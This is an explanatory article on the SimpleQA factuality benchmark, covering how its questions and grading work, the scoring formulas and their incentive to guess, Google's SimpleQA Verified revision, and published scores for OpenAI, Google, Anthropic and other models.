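# How AI models have scored on the SimpleQA factuality test since 2024

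## What SimpleQA asks and how answers are scored

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released on 30 October 2024. It tests what a language model can recall from its training (its parametric knowledge), so the model answers without web search or other tools. Each question has one accepted answer, and a second language model, the grader, marks each response by comparing it with that answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, called the test an industry standard less than a year after its release. They also found enough wrong with it to publish a corrected set of 1,000 questions. Some later scores come from this Google set, also called SimpleQA Verified, instead of the original.

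OpenAI wanted a new test because the old ones had become too easy. Its launch announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), described two older question sets, TriviaQA from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019, as saturated because leading models already did so well on them that the scores carried little information. OpenAI chose questions with one-line answers because a long response can contain dozens of factual claims, and checking them all is slow and open to dispute. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that nobody knew whether a model that does well on short questions also gets its facts right in long responses.

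### Writing and checking the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write the questions. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another asks on which U.S. television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first aired (KVOS-TV).

The trainers had to write questions with a single indisputable answer. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, be supported by a web page, and be available by the end of 2023, so that the task would be the same for models with different training cutoffs.

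The questions also had to be hard. For each draft, the trainer looked at responses from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one of the four was wrong. For most of the work all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end OpenAI swapped one for the weaker GPT-3.5, which let some easier questions through. (The launch announcement has a looser version of the rule, in which "most questions" had to trip up GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.)

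A model with 40% accuracy on SimpleQA gets fewer than 60% of ordinary factual questions wrong, because the trainers threw out the questions that all four models could answer. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, missed this in its first report and published a correction two days later.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed. The pair also had to find sources on at least two different websites. Those websites were not very varied, since Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

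To estimate how many faulty questions remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions chosen at random. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader was wrong on 15, the trainer had answered incompletely on seven, and the trainer had contradicted the cited source on six. The other 28, or 2.8% of the sample, were faults in the questions themselves. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and a few questions had two right answers.

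Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate of the answer key at around 3%. This estimate comes from one sample, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. At a 3% error rate, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 97%, because it would lose points on the faulty questions. A model could score higher if it matched a bad answer by luck, or if its training data included the same mistaken web page that the trainers used.

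### Three grades and the scores built from them

The grader gives each response one of three grades. "Correct" means that the response contains the accepted answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means that any part of the response contradicts the accepted answer, even if the model hedged. "Not attempted", or an abstention, means that the response neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

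Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, to which the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded "incorrect", even if the addition is tentative. A response that suggests looking it up is graded "not attempted". When asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that answers only "Malia" is graded "incorrect", while one that names Malia and says it is unsure about the other child is graded "not attempted".

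OpenAI's researchers did not formally study the grader's reliability, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two.

All the usual scores are calculated from the numbers of correct (*c*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*n*) responses. The table applies the formulas to Wei and colleagues' November 2024 results on the original SimpleQA for two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model had web search. All figures are percentages.

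| Score | Formula | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + n) | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (c + i + n) | 60.8 | 36.1 |
| Abstention rate | n / (c + i + n) | 1.0 | 35.0 |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i) | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 38.4 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o attempted 99.0% of the questions and answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, so its accuracy when attempted was 38.6%. Wei and colleagues report 38.0%, which must be an error, because accuracy when attempted divides the same number of correct answers by an equal or smaller number of questions and so can't be lower than overall accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 65.0% of the questions and answered 28.9% of all questions correctly, so its accuracy when attempted was 44.5%.

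So GPT-4o got more questions right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more often right when it gave an answer. GPT-4o almost never abstained, and its hallucination rate was much the higher of the two. One might worry that the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because the trainers had screened the questions against OpenAI's own models. Wei and colleagues ran the Claude models partly to check for this, and took their low scores as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models in general. (GPT-4o's own figure also moves a little: the results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the code repository for the test, has 38.8 to 40.1 for three dated versions.)

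Sources define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to mean the share of all SimpleQA questions that a model answers wrongly, as in the table. But *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a separate factual test, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. That formula would give GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 98.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a rate of 50.8% from the same SimpleQA responses.

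### Why the F-score can reward guessing

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is surest of. But guessing often improves the F-score, a weakness that the researcher Adam Kalai pointed out to OpenAI before publication.

Consider a model that has one question left after *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* abstentions. If it abstains, its F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + n + 1). If it guesses, with probability *q* of being right, its expected F-score is (2c + 2q) / (2c + 2i + n + 2). Guessing is better whenever *q* is greater than c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), which is half the F-score it would get by abstaining. Since an F-score cannot exceed 100%, a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected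 F-score, as Wei and colleagues prove. The threshold is much lower for a model with a low score. At GPT-4o's level, any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have helped.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had guessed on every question it declined and got a fifth of those guesses right, its accuracy would have risen from 28.9% to 35.9% and its F-score from 35.0% to 35.9%. But its hallucination rate would also have risen, from 36.1% to 64.1%, and most users would consider it a worse model.

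Plain accuracy encourages guessing even more, because it scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep guessing partly because most popular tests are graded this way.

Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative without the loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, so the average score is (c − p·i) / (c + i + n). Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p). Kalai and colleagues start instead from the confidence *t* that a model should have before it answers, and set the penalty at t / (1 − t). A 50% threshold gives a penalty of 1 point, and a 90% threshold gives 9. With a 9-point penalty, a model must be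 right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested came close.

The ranking of the two models in the table depends on the penalty. With p = 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.38, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher at any larger penalty.

The penalty score requires someone to pick *p*, and the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use. It also gives zero to a model that declines every question, and at *p* = 1 that zero would beat the scores of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jackson and colleagues, who adopted the penalty score with *p* = 1 for their own test, acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have come fourth among the 36 they ranked. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should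 state the penalty. Otherwise the model loses points for taking risks without having been told the size of the penalty.

Google kept the F-score as its headline number for SimpleQA Verified. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the same questions independently, reports plain accuracy, which it says is easier to interpret (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*).

### How Google made SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues thought the original question set was repetitive, unbalanced and sometimes wrong, so they cut it down in stages. The original contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and almost a third of all its answers were dates.

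| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates, in two passes | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 |
| Rebalance answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Remove disputed answers | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all three reference models solved | 1,000 |

In the third cut, Google removed 809 questions because they relied on websites that use a standard file to restrict what AI companies may do with their pages. The rebalancing reduced the share of answers that are dates from 32.8% to 22%. For the disputed answers, the researchers compared the answer key with the pages it cited and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They corrected some entries and discarded the questions they could not settle.

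The original grading prompt requires numbers to be correct "to the last significant figure", but its own example accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Google replaced this rule with an acceptable range written into each numeric answer. Responses generally have to be exact for small counts, within about 1% for medium-sized quantities and within about 5% for very large ones. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the answer key lists 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

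The researchers also revised the rest of the grading prompt. They ran the old grader ten times on the same responses and read the ones whose grades varied most. Under the new prompt, the grader judges only the part of a response that directly answers the question and ignores extra detail that does not contradict the key. If a model offers several candidate answers, it is graded on the one it settles on, or counted as abstaining if it never settles. A response that offered three possible pairs of names for the Obama children is therefore not attempted under Google's prompt, whereas OpenAI's prompt graded it as incorrect, which counts towards the hallucination rate.

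Cleaning up the answer key made the test easier, so Google compensated by favouring hard questions. When choosing among similar questions, it preferred ones that GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. In the last step, it removed 73 questions that all three had answered correctly.

The two adjustments roughly cancelled out on average, but selecting questions that particular models got wrong is likely to lower the scores of those models and perhaps of closely related ones. In Google's September 2025 tests without tools, GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original.

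## OpenAI's scores from o1 to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

For about a year after releasing SimpleQA, OpenAI used it as a standard measure of hallucination in its own models. In May 2025, the company's public results page, the *Safety evaluations hub*, listed only two hallucination tests: SimpleQA and PersonQA, an OpenAI set of questions about people.

The scores below come from Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI's *simple-evals* table, and three system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models: the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025). The o-series models and the "thinking" versions of GPT-5 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

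| Model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Implied abstention (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Nov 2024 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | Wei and colleagues |
| o1 | Feb 2025 | 47 | 44 | 9 | GPT-4.5 launch post |
| o3-mini | Feb 2025 | 15 | 80.3 | 4.7 | GPT-4.5 launch post |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 62.5 | 37.1 | 0.4 | GPT-4.5 launch post |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 41.6 | | | *simple-evals* |
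| o3 | Apr 2025 | 49 | 51 | 0 | o3 system card |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 20 | 79 | 1 | o3 system card |
| o3 (later figure) | Aug 2025 | 54 | 46 | 0 | GPT-5 system card |
| o4-mini (later figure) | Aug 2025 | 24 | 75 | 1 | GPT-5 system card |
| gpt-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | 55 | 40 | 5 | GPT-5 system card |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Aug 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 | GPT-5 system card |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Aug 2025 | 11 | 31 | 58 | GPT-5 system card |
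| gpt-5-main | Aug 2025 | 46 | 47 | 7 | GPT-5 system card |
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August version | Oct 2025 | 46 | 49 | 5 | GPT-5 addendum |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October version | Oct 2025 | 44 | 52 | 4 | GPT-5 addendum |

All of these are scores on the original SimpleQA. OpenAI did not state the search setting in the GPT-4.5 post or the October addendum, but it describes the SimpleQA runs on its hub as having no browsing. The date for GPT-4.1 is that of the model version, and its other cells are blank because *simple-evals* lists accuracy only. Implied abstention is whatever remains after subtracting the other two figures from 100, so where OpenAI rounded to whole percentages it could be off by a point. (In its system cards OpenAI describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers", which is misleading, since the accuracy figures are shares of all questions.)

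### GPT-4.5 and the effect of model size

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and used SimpleQA as its evidence that the model had "deeper world knowledge". GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 37.1%, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 24.3 points higher than GPT-4o's, and its hallucination rate was 24.7 points lower. Declining explains almost none of this improvement, because GPT-4.5 abstained on only about 0.4% of the questions, or roughly 17 of 4,326. It was no better than GPT-4o at recognising what it didn't know, and gave a wrong answer to about 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

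OpenAI credited the gain to larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. The *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) makes the same argument and supports it with scores from PersonQA, on which GPT-4.5 reached 78% accuracy, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o.

The *simple-evals* table gives some independent support for this, because larger models in it scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 scored 41.6%, GPT-4.1 mini 16.8% and GPT-4.1 nano 7.6%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-4o mini 9.5%. Among the reasoning models, o1 scored 42.6% and o1-mini 7.6%.

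OpenAI lets users choose how much effort a reasoning model puts into an answer. It tested three models at three effort settings, and extra reasoning made no visible difference to their scores.

| Model | Low effort | Default | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

These are SimpleQA accuracy percentages, and differences of less than a point on 4,326 questions could easily be chance. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change in effort raised o3-mini from 67.6% to 77.2%. Working through a problem helps when the answer follows from things the model already knows, but it won't recover a fact the model never retained, such as the year a Colombian town was founded.

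The contrast is sharpest between o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The smaller model, o4-mini, scored higher on GPQA (77.6% to 69.5%) and on a competition mathematics test (97.5% to 87.1%), but it scored 20.2% on SimpleQA, while GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its table can't isolate the cause. The table identifies the smaller models only by labels such as "mini", without giving their sizes, and models in the same family may also differ in their training. GPT-4.5 had changes to its architecture, optimisation and later training, as well as more computing power and data. The effort comparison varies only how long a finished reasoning model works on a question, so it doesn't test whether training a model to reason affects its recall.

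### GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a combination of a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with software that chooses between them. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking had 55% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate. GPT-4.5 had done better on both measures at its launch, so it would score higher than gpt-5-thinking whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

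OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, which had 54% accuracy and a 46% hallucination rate, and described the result as a slight improvement in hallucination. It left GPT-4.5 out of the comparison. A harsher test run probably doesn't explain the gap with GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's August figures for GPT-4o and o3 were about five points higher than its earlier ones. GPT-5 may be a smaller model, but this is a guess because the sizes of the two models haven't been published. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and was already considering whether to keep offering it to developers.

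Two months later, on 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. In the October addendum, it reported that accuracy had fallen from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate had risen from 49% to 52%, but didn't explain why. The changes are small, and with rounding the drop in accuracy could be little more than noise.

The biggest change in the GPT-5 family was that the small models abstained more often. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, close to the 24% for its predecessor, o4-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong.

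o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores better if more than about 0.04 points are deducted for each wrong answer. It also has a higher F-score (29.7% to 24.1%), even though that metric can reward guessing.

In April 2025, o3's accuracy on SimpleQA was two points higher than o1's, but its hallucination rate was seven points higher and it had almost entirely stopped abstaining. OpenAI observed that o3 tended to make more claims, both correct and false. It considered the effect minor on SimpleQA and stronger on PersonQA, where o3's hallucination rate was 33% and o1's was 16%.

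### Why accuracy rankings reward guessing

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used the comparison between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini to argue that ranking models by accuracy encourages hallucination, because accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show under simplified assumptions that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but when developers compare versions of a model by accuracy, one that declines looks worse than an otherwise identical one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few more hallucination tests won't do much, and that the main benchmarks need new scoring.

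This requires models to have some idea of when they are guessing, and there is evidence that they do. Wei and colleagues asked several models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, more confident answers were also more often correct, but the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy.

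A small model can also decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in the language, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence. Consistent with this, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a hallucination rate well below that of the much more knowledgeable gpt-5-thinking.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested four companies' models on all 4,326 questions, with and without a simple method for catching guesses, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5, but the instructions for its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, identify it as GPT-5.2 and list no search tool.

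The method cut GPT-5.2's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. It also reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. (The error rates here follow from the paper's scores with a 1-point penalty, which were 5 and 28 per hundred questions.)

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a stated 1-point penalty, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 18 to 30. With no penalty, they told the model to always answer and to choose the better of its two attempts, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 51%. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the questions stated the scoring. This would be expected if it had been declining some questions it could answer, since gpt-5-thinking-mini could have closed the two-point gap by correctly answering just 1 in 26 of the questions it declined.

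These results show that a useful safeguard can lower a model's accuracy score. They don't show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers trying to raise accuracy. Working that out would require knowing how companies choose between versions, and OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

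### Short answers and ordinary use

A more basic objection to SimpleQA is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot to answer isolated trivia questions. The GPT-5 results give this objection some support. gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored almost the same on SimpleQA, but OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in long answers, both with and without browsing.

OpenAI took the prompts for this comparison from two public tests. LongFact has prompts for detailed responses about particular objects or general concepts, and FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and another used the web to check them. The resulting hallucination rate is the share of claims that were false, which is a different measure from SimpleQA's hallucination rate.

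The table compares each model's SimpleQA score with its biography results in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's system card. All figures are percentages from August 2025, without web access.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | False claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 3.7 |
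| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 7.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 37.7 |

SimpleQA accuracy is a poor predictor of the false-claim rates in the last column. The two larger GPT-5 thinking models made false claims at the same rate, although one answered more than twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as the other. The SimpleQA hallucination rate is a slightly better predictor, since o4-mini is worst on both measures and gpt-5-thinking-mini is best or joint best, but o3 doesn't fit the pattern at all.

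The fivefold improvement also depends heavily on using o3 as the baseline. GPT-4o, an older model, made far fewer errors than o3 in biographies. Its error rates on the two parts of LongFact were 0.9% and 1.1%, slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's 1.1% and 1.4%.

One likely reason for the difference between short and long answers is that a model writing a biography can leave out a date it isn't sure of and still write a useful response. A SimpleQA question may require that exact date, and OpenAI deliberately kept questions that models got wrong. A model could therefore become much more reliable in long answers without learning any new facts.

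OpenAI's test on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations is closer still to ordinary use. With browsing on, the share of false claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The corresponding reductions in SimpleQA hallucination rate were only about 13% and 10%. One weakness of the conversation test is that a language model has to grade open-ended claims without an answer key. People who checked the claims for OpenAI agreed with the grader 75% of the time, though OpenAI's review of the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch errors the people missed.

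### What OpenAI has reported since GPT-5

OpenAI stopped adding new models to *simple-evals* in July 2025, just before GPT-5 came out, and several of its later factuality claims are based on other tests. For GPT-5.2, it again used prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5, so GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

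The baseline safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include neither SimpleQA nor another general hallucination test. They include HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, on which GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3%. HealthBench measures the quality and safety of health advice, which is much broader than factual recall.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). The software company Tosea found no hallucination rate in the preview post for the next model, GPT-5.6. After an update to GPT-5.6 Sol in August, OpenAI reported that the model's responses contained a factual error about 68% less often than those of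 GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*).

OpenAI's researchers still used SimpleQA in the GPT-5.2 experiment. The company may have changed the version on its safety hub. An unofficial guide, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, labels the test there "simpleqa-verified" but gives its size as 4,000 questions, while Google's SimpleQA Verified has 1,000.

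## Scores for Gemini, Claude and other developers' models

While OpenAI was turning to other factuality tests, Google regularly included SimpleQA in its comparison tables. It reported Gemini 2.5's scores on the original test, published SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, and reported Gemini 3's scores on the new version when it launched the model that November. Google also tested many rival models, so several of the Claude, GPT and Grok scores below were measured by a competitor.

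### Gemini 2.5 on the original test

In Google DeepMind's May 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview version of the model scored 50.8% on SimpleQA, compared with 49.4% for OpenAI's o3, 43.6% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta, 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 30.1% for DeepSeek's R1. Gemini's small lead over o3 could be due to chance. The table had no score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left out GPT-4.5, which had scored 62.5% in OpenAI's own test in February.

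By mid-2025, Google DeepMind was reporting 54.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its newer table also gave scores for two smaller models with reasoning, which Google calls "thinking", switched on and off. The table below shows their SimpleQA accuracy alongside their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | SimpleQA, thinking off | SimpleQA, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | AIME, thinking on |
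|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.7 | 13.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | 26.9 | 61.6 | 72.0 |

OpenAI's tests at different effort settings compared shorter and longer reasoning. Google's table compares some reasoning with none, and the effect on SimpleQA is still small. The 1.1-point gain for Flash could be chance, though the 2.3-point gain for Flash-Lite probably isn't. A small gain makes sense because a few questions need some working out. Haas and colleagues classified 3.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as having several steps. One question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which a model can calculate if it remembers both birth dates.

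Neither Google table shows whether the models could use search on SimpleQA. They almost certainly could not, since Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answered nearly every question correctly on SimpleQA Verified.

### Google's September 2025 comparison

For their paper on SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues tested 13 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used each model's standard settings without tools, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the difference in percentage points between a model's F-scores on SimpleQA Verified and on the original SimpleQA. The hallucination rates are calculated from the paper's figures for attempted and correct answers.

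| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Accuracy when attempted | F-score | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 40.1 | 39.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
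| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 32.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 33.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 | +1.1 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 24.2 | 14.4 | +0.7 |
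| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 | −0.4 |

Google designed this test and ran it on its own and competitors' models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest F-score when Google ran the original questions (55.1%, against 50.5% for GPT-5), so Google's revisions don't explain its lead. Google published the questions and the evaluation code, so anyone can repeat the test.

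Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is less certain because it depends on who tested GPT-5. OpenAI's launch figures for gpt-5-thinking on the original test give an F-score of about 56%, which would put it level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.5, which had a higher published score than either, wasn't among the 13 models tested.

Haas and colleagues also tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they revised the question set. It rose from 54.0% to 56.5% when they removed questions with disputed answers, and then to 58.4% when they added acceptable ranges for numeric answers. It fell to 55.6% when they dropped the 73 questions that all three reference models had answered correctly.

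The effects of the corrections and the harder selection cancelled out for some models but not others. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the revised set, and o4-mini scored significantly higher. A likely reason for the drops is that Google preferred questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model had got wrong. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had got those questions wrong too, and none of the three newer Gemini models in the table scored significantly lower.

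The effect on the ranking was small. If the models were ranked by their F-scores on the original, Claude Opus 4 would move up from seventh to sixth and Claude Sonnet 4 from eleventh to tenth. The top five would stay in the same order.

### Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 4. Claude declined almost two-thirds of the questions, while Gemini answered nearly all of them. On the questions they answered, the models were about equally accurate, at 55.9% for Gemini and 54.1% for Claude.

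The questions Claude Opus 4 declined can't fully explain why its accuracy was lower than Gemini's. To match Gemini, it would have had to answer 56% of those questions correctly, a higher rate than it achieved on the questions it did answer. So it almost certainly could have answered fewer of the test's questions correctly than Gemini, even if it declined some that it could have gotten right.

Whether Claude did worse than Gemini overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *p* points, Gemini scores 55.3 − 43.6p per hundred questions and Claude scores 19.2 − 16.3p. The scores are equal when *p* is about 1.3, and Claude ranks higher at any larger penalty. A penalty of 1.3 suits a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 57% likely to be correct.

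At that penalty, though, both models score about −2, while a model that declined every question would score zero. So a user who minds wrong answers enough to prefer Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would be better off not relying on either model's memory for questions this obscure.

### Gemini 3 and the tables that followed

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 with a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same test, which is within chance variation of the September result. The 17.6-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro exceeds chance variation, since sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 3 points either way.

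In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) said that Gemini 3's score on SimpleQA Verified showed "great progress on factual accuracy" and that the model could solve complex problems in science and mathematics "with a high degree of reliability". The score supports the first claim but is little evidence for the second, because the test's questions are about facts such as where the biologist David Hibbett took his first degree.

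Google's launch results also listed GPT-5.1 at 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29.3%. The GPT-5.1 figure is surprising because Google had measured GPT-5 at 50.9% two months earlier. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. It may have abstained more often, but a single percentage can't show whether it did.

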